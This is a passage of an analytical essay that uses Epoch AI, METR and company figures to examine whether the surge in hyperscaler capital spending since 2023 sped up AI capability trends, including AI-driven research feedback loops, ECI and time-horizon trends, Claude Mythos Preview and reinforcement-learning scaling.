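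One company can escape the shortage by outbidding others, but companies can't all do this at once. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they had taken all the rest, their combined compute would have been 3.3 to 5 times as large, enough to put their training runs about five to seven months ahead. They would also have had to take chips away from serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than supply.

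### Capability thresholds and AI that speeds up research

A lead of a few months can have large consequences if it takes a model past a threshold. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task in 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it in 90%. METR's results suggest that models can go from almost never to almost always succeeding at a task within a few years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) disputes this.

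Even if thresholds are sharp, they don't lengthen the lead. A developer that is ten months ahead passes each threshold ten months early. The exception is a threshold beyond which AI speeds up AI research, since passing it early also speeds up later progress.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a feedback loop could sustain itself, by which they mean that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. On their simplifying assumptions, the condition is:

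return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research, which is the ratio of their growth rates, is about 1. The capability gain from algorithms is about 6.5 on the ECI scale, assuming better algorithms help as much as more compute. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

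Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to a compound gain of 9% for each of those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures people's work, which is only one input to research. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up in engineering at 1.6 and the resulting speed-up in AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2. If research productivity had risen by a factor of 1.6 over those 16 points, the gain would be 3% a point.

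A loop can make progress much faster without sustaining itself. At 9% a point, the three terms multiply to about 0.56, so each improvement leads to another 0.56 times as large. The second further improvement is 0.32 times the size of the original, and so on, for a total of 2.3 times the original improvement. A surge would eventually bring 2.3 times as many years of progress, counted at the old rate, as it would without the loop. But normal progress would speed up by the same factor, so the loop would not lengthen the developer's lead, in months, over a rival with the same loop.

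Newer evidence suggests that AI already speeds up research considerably. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But a 1.9-fold speedup doesn't show that the acceleration will compound, since a loop with a strength of 0.56 would eventually raise the pace even more than that and then hold it steady.

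Cunningham and colleagues expect the research gain from each ECI point to rise as models improve, so the loop could pass the threshold later. It could also pass the threshold for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. If two parts of training each take half the computation and AI cuts one of them to a tenth, total efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. Even eliminating that part's computation would only double efficiency, and further progress would depend on the part that AI hadn't improved.

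### Measured and assumed values

The formula for a larger training run is better supported by evidence than the research formulas, because its inputs are estimated from real AI models, while their exponents are mostly modelling choices.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | 4 to 5 times | Estimated from known models, with little data since 2024 |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | 3 times, though one estimate is 10 | Estimated; depends partly on how much of the training process it covers |
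| ECI gain from 2.72 times the compute | 6.5 points | Fitted to Epoch AI's data |
| Yearly growth in research input | About 3 times | Inferred from estimates of staff and chips; spending shares unknown |
| Exponent on R&D compute | 0.5 or 0.45 | Assumed by Gan; a modelling choice by Greenblatt |
| How easily compute replaces researchers | Unknown | Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree |
| Research gain for each ECI point | 9%, probably less | Rough calculation from a staff survey |

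Even the better-measured values give a wide range of results. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, a training run ten times the normal size is worth seven months of progress instead of ten. The formula also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which may be wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure the research exponents by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and labour, but note that this would be expensive. As a cheaper option, they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the compute, twice the researchers, or both. But the competing formulas hardly differ for a doubling. Twice the compute raises the pace by 41% in the product form with equal exponents and by 38% when ρ is −0.4. The gap becomes large only when compute rises tenfold or more while the number of researchers stays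 the same, and managers have much less experience of that.

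## Where the money has gone since 2023

The companies that build AI data centres have raised their spending far above its earlier rate. This could have caused model capabilities to jump above trend only if much of the increase went to research and training, and there is no clear sign that final training runs grew faster than before.

### When spending left its earlier trend

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives annual totals from 2020. Spending grew from $97 billion that year to $159 billion in 2022, or about 28% a year. The last column shows what spending would have been if it had kept growing at that rate after 2022.

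| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Change on the year | At 28% a year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 159 | +21% | 159 |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% | 204 |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% | 261 |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% | 334 |
| 2026 (analysts' consensus) | 777 | +87% | 427 |
| 2027 (forecast) | about 1,100 | +42% | 547 |

Capex growth stopped in 2023 and resumed in 2024 at twice the old rate. Because 2023 was so weak, spending was still slightly below the old trend line in 2024 and didn't cross it until 2025. The 2026 total is 1.8 times what the old rate would have produced, which puts capex about 2.4 years ahead of trend. That estimate is uncertain because the old rate is based on only two years of growth. If the true earlier rate was 20%, the lead is 4.7 years.

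Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* dates the change a little earlier, to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Since then, the combined capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70% a year, and it came close to $500 billion in 2025. These figures include new finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases) as well as cash spending.

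Spending on AI chips rose sharply before total capex did. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, more than quadrupled its AI-related sales in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Total capex fell slightly that year by Vanguard's count, so either the hyperscalers moved money into AI from other uses or other buyers accounted for the increase.

Spending may have accelerated again in 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that the same five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. At the 70% annual growth seen since 2023, they would have spent about $180 billion, so the quarter was five or six months ahead of trend. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) counts only Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and finds that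 they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before, which is less than two months ahead of trend. It includes finance leases and leaves out Oracle, whose capex rose 235% in its latest quarter, according to IT-Online. Both estimates assume that spending was on trend a year earlier.

Wall Street underestimated the 2026 increase. The consensus forecast for the year's AI capex rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures in The Next Web (2026). But Epoch AI projected $770 billion for the five companies by extending the trend since 2023.

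### Totals for different groups of companies

Published spending totals for 2026 differ by more than $200 billion, mainly because they cover different companies. Fitzgerald adds up the plans of the four largest spenders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also includes Oracle. Estimates from the credit-rating agency Moody's, reported in Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*, add the cloud company CoreWeave to those five. The research firm TrendForce leaves out CoreWeave and adds four Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

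| Companies | 2026 | 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion (company plans) | About $1 trillion | Fitzgerald |
| Those four and Oracle | $770 billion (trend) | Over $1 trillion (trend) | Epoch AI |
| Those five and CoreWeave | Over $800 billion | Possibly over $1 trillion | Moody's, in Key4biz |
| Those five, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion | TrendForce, in Telecompaper |

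Oracle expects to spend $90–95 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2027, up from about $55.7 billion the year before, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

The plans for 2027 are still vague. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon as expecting to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet as expecting capex to "increase significantly". TrendForce's forecast implies growth of 60% and Vanguard's 42%, both slower than the 70% a year since 2023. None of these groups includes SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Financial Times reporting in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

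### From capital expenditure to working chips

Much of this money buys things other than AI chips. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) puts the AI share of the five companies' 2026 capex at roughly 75%. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. If the other companies divide their AI spending in the same way, about half of the five companies' capex goes on AI servers and networking equipment.

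Higher prices account for some of that half. Chips and memory were getting more expensive, and Meta attributed one increase in its 2026 forecast to "higher component pricing". Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind that sits right beside the processor. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the two main bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were this memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins it to the processor. The companies don't publish how much of the 2026 increase went on higher prices, so the real growth in purchases is uncertain.

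Over several years, however, better chips have more than offset the rising price of components. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Most of the gain came after mid-2024, when customers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If spending grows 1.7-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, purchases of computing power should grow about 2.5-fold a year, which matches Epoch AI's direct estimate of growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips since 2024.

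The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023, before most of the money was spent, and has grown more slowly since. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further, but the change isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

New chips also take time to come into use. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit) by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running. A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows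 most of its compute goes to R&D*. Much of the money companies spend in 2026 probably can't affect a model before 2027 or 2028.

### Customers, experiments and final training runs

The five leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. The rest went to other AI companies and to systems that have little to do with frontier models, such as those that choose advertisements.

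A developer can therefore increase its compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total about tripled in 2025.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on R&D. This is true of most companies with available figures, but it is unclear whether it is true of OpenAI.

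| Company and period | R&D | Serving users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Reported figures, in Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | Press reports, in Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% | Share prospectus, in Tom's Hardware |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 79% | 21% | Share prospectus, in Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | Share prospectus, in Epoch AI |

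The Anthropic figures for 2026 are the most informative, because they come from a frontier company that had to disclose its finances to investors. Its compute bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that the part for training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold, from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.9 billion. Anthropic had more customer demand than it could serve throughout this period, so it wasn't just using chips that would otherwise have been idle. OpenAI's R&D compute spending seems to have grown much more slowly, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $8 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure assumes that half of its reported $16 billion compute bill went to R&D.

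In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether other developers also put only about a tenth of their R&D compute spending into final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024. They estimated that training the released models accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the actual computation than of spending.

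Capex and final training runs are only loosely connected, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the five developers use 40% of the world's AI compute, put half of that into R&D, and use a tenth of their R&D compute for final runs. Final runs would then use 2% of the world's AI compute. Because that share is so small, the compute used for them could grow much faster than capex for several years, or stop growing while capex doubled.

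### Whether training compute grew faster after 2023

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. This growth is close to the trend since 2010 and did not visibly accelerate after 2023, so the surge in spending seems to have sustained the existing trend.

The cost of a frontier training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year, because training compute grows much faster than chips improve. A developer that spent $100 million on a run in 2023 would need to spend about $4.3 billion in 2026 to keep its training compute on trend. Without the surge in spending, this would have become difficult sooner. If spending on AI chips had grown by only 28% a year, purchases of computing power would have grown about 1.9-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. But final training runs use so little of the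 total computing power that developers might have kept them on trend for some time anyway, by using less for experiments or for serving customers.

The leading developers don't publish their training compute, so nobody outside the companies knows whether the trend has held for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI says it has little data on such models after early 2025. The largest run it knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year from there, one in November 2026 would use more than 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

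Final runs may have fallen behind for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in scaling up pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies had found that they could get similar gains from reasoning for a small fraction of the cost, and they were putting a lot of compute into experiments. Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, thought pre-training would resume once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

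The machines for larger runs did exist. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI also estimates that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Together, these trends would allow training compute at a single site to grow about 4.6-fold a year, which is close to the old trend but no faster. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of Anthropic's recent speed-up.

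A sharp rise in training compute above the old trend therefore looks unlikely, and a shortfall in 2025 is quite possible. If the surge made models better than the trend would predict, it probably did so mostly through R&D compute.

### Cash, power and memory

The hyperscalers paid for most of the build-out from their own profits, which no longer cover it. The Decoder reported Epoch AI's calculation that their capex was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, so capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In their latest quarter, the five companies did spend more than their operations generated, by $31.8 billion, and only Microsoft's operating cash flow covered its spending. For Fitzgerald's four companies, annual free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion.

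They have turned to lenders and investors for the rest. The five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that hyperscaler capex could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, with free cash flow at about minus $163 billion. Moody's put the five companies' adjusted debt at about $770 billion in mid-2026. They also had $2.8 trillion of commitments, most of them not counted in that figure, including about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun. Moody's thinks most of the companies can borrow more, but that higher financing costs could eventually slow their spending. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months.

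More money wouldn't quickly relieve the physical shortages. According to Moody's, customers have already booked nearly all the AI memory that manufacturers can supply in 2027 and 2028. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth kind. Connecting to the power grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European centres, so the developers of several American projects plan to generate their own electricity.

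Training runs also can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because the developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. It expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. If runs then stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster.

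Frontier developers can quadruple their compute every year for a while by taking a larger share of the world's total. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of the total and grow a third faster than the industry. They have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could keep quadrupling their compute every year only if the whole industry's capex more than doubled every year. If capex were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $4 trillion in 2029.

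## Whether capability trends steepened, and when

Frontier models have improved roughly twice as fast since 2024 as in the few years before. But the speedup began before most of the new capital spending could have put chips into operation, and the pace of improvement then stayed nearly constant while spending accelerated.

### The bend in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The 17 models that set a new record when they came out make up the frontier. Epoch AI compared one straight line through these records with two lines that meet at a bend. Of the 5,000 bend dates it tried, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

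A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI used two standard tests that penalise the extra flexibility. One favoured the bend by about 13 to 1 and the other by about 6 to 1. In 2,000 random redraws of the data, the first test favoured the bend 90% of the time and the second about 80%. The pace therefore probably did change, but 17 data points are too few to show precisely when or by how much. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

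The slow pace before the bend is also an average of two different periods. In the same data, the record rose from 109 in December 2021 to 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year, nearly as fast as after the bend. Over the next eleven months it rose by less than one point. The bend may partly mark the end of a lull after GPT-4, and AI Impacts would not count a mere recovery from a lull as a jump. But the earliest scores are uncertain. The margin of error for GPT-3.5, from 2022, runs from 104 to 122.

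### A jump and a steeper line

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

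To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to a certain date and measured its prediction error on models from the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated both steps until the data ran out. This method penalises curves that fit past data closely but forecast poorly.

On three of the four measures, the best description was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The lines don't have to meet, so they allow for a jump as well as a steepening, and Epoch AI found both. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so the data can't show whether the new pace is steady or still rising. The two-line description also depends partly on hindsight, because no company had released a reasoning model by June 2024, when the ECI test begins, and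 a forecaster then couldn't have drawn a separate line for them.

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026, the reasoning line had reached 162, while the other line, if extended, would have reached about 144. That gap equals almost three years of progress at the old pace, and the steeper slope of the reasoning line accounts for about three-quarters of it.

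The jump was hard to see when it happened. The old trend gave a 90% chance that the next record would fall between about 127 and 138, and o1-mini scored 136.6. Only o1, which scored 142.7 in December, was clearly above that range.

Scores also began to rise faster among models without reasoning. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points in the thirteen months before April 2024, but by ten points in the eleven months after, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5. This could explain why the bend comes five months before the first reasoning model. The method could also explain it, because two lines that have to meet can't show a jump. If scores jumped, the second line would have to start rising before the jump to reach the later models. Reinforcement learning is a plausible common cause of the faster gains, since companies began to use it more heavily around then, but they also began to let models use more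 computation for each answer.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not recently trained models to work under such tight limits. The result is weak evidence against a general speed-up, because the data cover only about a year of models before the reasoning era. But the three measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

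### METR's time horizons

METR first estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, which increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days. METR later lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% to correct a modelling error, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Going from seven months to three or four roughly doubles the pace, similar to the speed-up on the ECI. Using METR's older figures, Epoch AI had found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024.

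The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the average time of people who completed a task as if it were exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in those times and for people who failed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

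The same proportional increase on METR's scale is harder to achieve at some points than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

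The best models were crossing this easy stretch just when the trend is supposed to have changed. In the figures Epoch AI used, the longest horizon rose from 5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 30 minutes with a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, doubling about every eight months. It then rose to nearly five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every four months. The horizon doubled faster where doubling is harder, so correcting the scale would make the acceleration larger.

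METR's time horizon estimates are imprecise for the most capable models. When a model completes almost every task, few failures are left to mark the upper limit of its horizon, and a handful of tasks can change the estimate a great deal. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which spans nearly four doublings, or about a year of progress. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats any value above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's 50% horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up again in 2026.

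### Work that is hard to score

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's summary, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

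Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the earlier tasks as too tidy. Software scores them automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes rarely have consequences. A flaw that affected every model equally would overstate their time horizons without making the trend steeper. But if companies began training their models on such tasks in 2024, the measured trend could have steepened while general ability improved much less.

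Records of real work support a middle position. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so their horizon more than doubled in seven months. That is at least METR's old pace, though staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

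Models' performance on real research is much lower than one would expect from METR's horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. Performance on real research has probably improved quickly since 2024, but OpenAI's published figures start in January 2026, too late to show whether improvement sped up in 2024.

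### Spending and capability compared

The table sets Vanguard's annual capex totals beside Epoch AI's record ECI scores.

| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Change on the year | Record ECI at year end | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 154 | −3% | 126.2 | about 7 |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% | 142.7 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% | 155.1 | 12.4 |
| 2026 | 777 (consensus) | +87% | 162.5 (June) | 7.4 (to June) |

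The biggest annual gain came in 2024, when capex was still slightly below its old trend, so the capex surge came too late to cause a bend in April of that year. The earlier surge in AI chip sales, in 2023, fits the dates better, because some of those chips would have been running experiments by early 2024. Training compute shows no matching acceleration, so if the chips contributed to the bend, they probably did so through research.

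Steady percentage growth in spending should produce a straight line on the ECI, because each doubling of training compute adds about the same number of points. But capex growth sped up from 2024, which could have steepened the line again.

No second bend had appeared by mid-2026. The record in Epoch AI's data rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. No record-setting model was more than about six weeks ahead of the straight line through them. A moderate change is still possible, because the uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score alone means the pace since GPT-5 could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the frontier has advanced by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index. That is 17% faster than Epoch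 AI's figure, but the choice of benchmarks could explain a difference that small.

The straight trend line may mean that the extra money did little for capability, since much of it went to serving customers, more expensive components and chips that were not yet running. If so, a smaller build-out would have produced much the same models by mid-2026.

Alternatively, companies may have needed the money just to maintain the pace, in which case it had a large effect without raising capability above trend. Training runs that stay on trend cost more every year, and research may need more and more experiments for each improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how compute raises ECI scores implies that the index would have risen by about seven points a year, half the actual rate, if training compute had stopped growing while algorithms kept improving at their usual rate.

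The index alone can't show which of these readings is right, because it records only what happened, and they differ about what would have happened with less money. Both may be partly right, since companies may have needed the growth in training compute but not all of the growth in capex. To separate them, researchers need cases in which spending and progress moved differently, such as companies that raised their budgets at different times. Much of the 2026 spending also hasn't reached a released model yet, so a straight line up to mid-2026 is no evidence about the effect of that spending.

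### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest candidate for a jump among models released in 2026. It appeared in April, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and was strikingly good at hacking. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

METR's results support the case for a jump. METR could say only that the model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, but the 80% horizon falls well within the range of task lengths. Todd had suggested in advance that an 80% horizon of about six hours would indicate acceleration. Naam puts the measured value at four hours, compared with about one hour for Opus 4.6. This is below Todd's threshold, but the horizon still doubled twice in two months, which would normally take six to eight months.

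One argument against a steeper trend is that Mythos Preview was a leap over earlier Claude models but close to the trend for the best models from any company. Outside analysts converted Anthropic's figure to Epoch AI's scale and got about 161, which Todd has heard is slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line was at 159.6 in early April, so a score of 161 would put Mythos Preview about five weeks ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 later the same month. A commenter on Todd's article noted that the two indexes don't really conflict, because the converted score comes from Anthropic's own data.

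Anthropic's faster pace was mostly catching up to the earlier frontier trend. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February, about eight weeks behind that trend. Anthropic reached 161 two months later, an increase that takes five months at the frontier's usual pace. Nearly two of the three months it gained closed the gap, and the rest put it about five weeks ahead. Only that lead could count as a jump, and it is within the margin of error.

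On long coding tasks the lead may have been real. Naam reports a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points, so a six-point gain should have produced 1.2 doublings, but the horizon doubled twice. However, Opus 4.6 had been on or slightly below the trend for 80% horizons, and a single model with wide margins of error is weak evidence for a jump.

If there was a jump, an unusually large training run might explain it. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as some evidence that the model is about five times as large. A fivefold increase in training compute is worth about seven months of progress at normal rates, so size alone could account for the whole gain over Opus 4.6. Todd thinks the most plausible explanations are a larger training run, a chance result or catching up. He doubts that AI had made Anthropic's researchers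 productive enough to cause the jump. But price is only a rough guide to size, and METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's wider acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Scores from three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October 2026, make the company's progress look more like a steepening than a one-off jump at Mythos Preview. As Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges, one could argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once at Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. Public charts plot each model at its release date, so when a company holds models back, outsiders can mistake the start of a steepening for a jump or miss it altogether.

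## Reinforcement learning as an underfunded method that received money

Reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning tasks is the best test so far of whether the AlphaGo pattern can recur inside companies that are already rich. RL is an old technique, but until 2024 language model developers spent very little on using it to train models on problems that software can check, such as maths questions with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. Nearly all training compute went to pre-training. The leading companies then increased their RL compute much faster than their total budgets grew.

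### How a method can outgrow its budget

Two things determine how fast a method's compute grows:

growth in the method's compute = growth in total compute × (new share ÷ old share)

Suppose a method uses 1% of a company's training compute, and a year later it uses 50% of a total that is five times as large. Its compute has grown 5 × 50 = 250-fold. At the normal rate of fivefold a year, that growth would have taken about 3.4 years, so the method is 2.4 years ahead of trend in compute, though not necessarily in results. The company's other methods lose little, because their compute still grows two and a half times even though their share falls from 99% to 50%.

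The company can't repeat this, because a share of 50% can at most double. If the share stays at 50%, the method's compute grows fivefold in the second year, the same as the company's total compute. The theory therefore predicts fast gains and then a slowdown, even if the company keeps raising its total spending as fast as before.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) reported that RL compute had apparently risen tenfold between o1 and o3, OpenAI's first two generations of reasoning models, which came out four months apart. It forecast that if tenfold increases continued every few months, RL would catch up with total training compute, perhaps within a year, and could then grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. A method that starts at 1% of total training compute and grows tenfold every four months reaches half of the total in eight and a half months. If it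 starts at 0.1%, it reaches half only five months later.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same opportunity in a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes. He wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise this spending to hundreds of millions and then billions. He called the moment a "crossover point". At those prices, any large developer could have paid for the early gains out of its existing budget. The first reasoning models therefore provide evidence about the effect of changing priorities, but little about the effect of a surge in total spending.

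### What developers spent on RL

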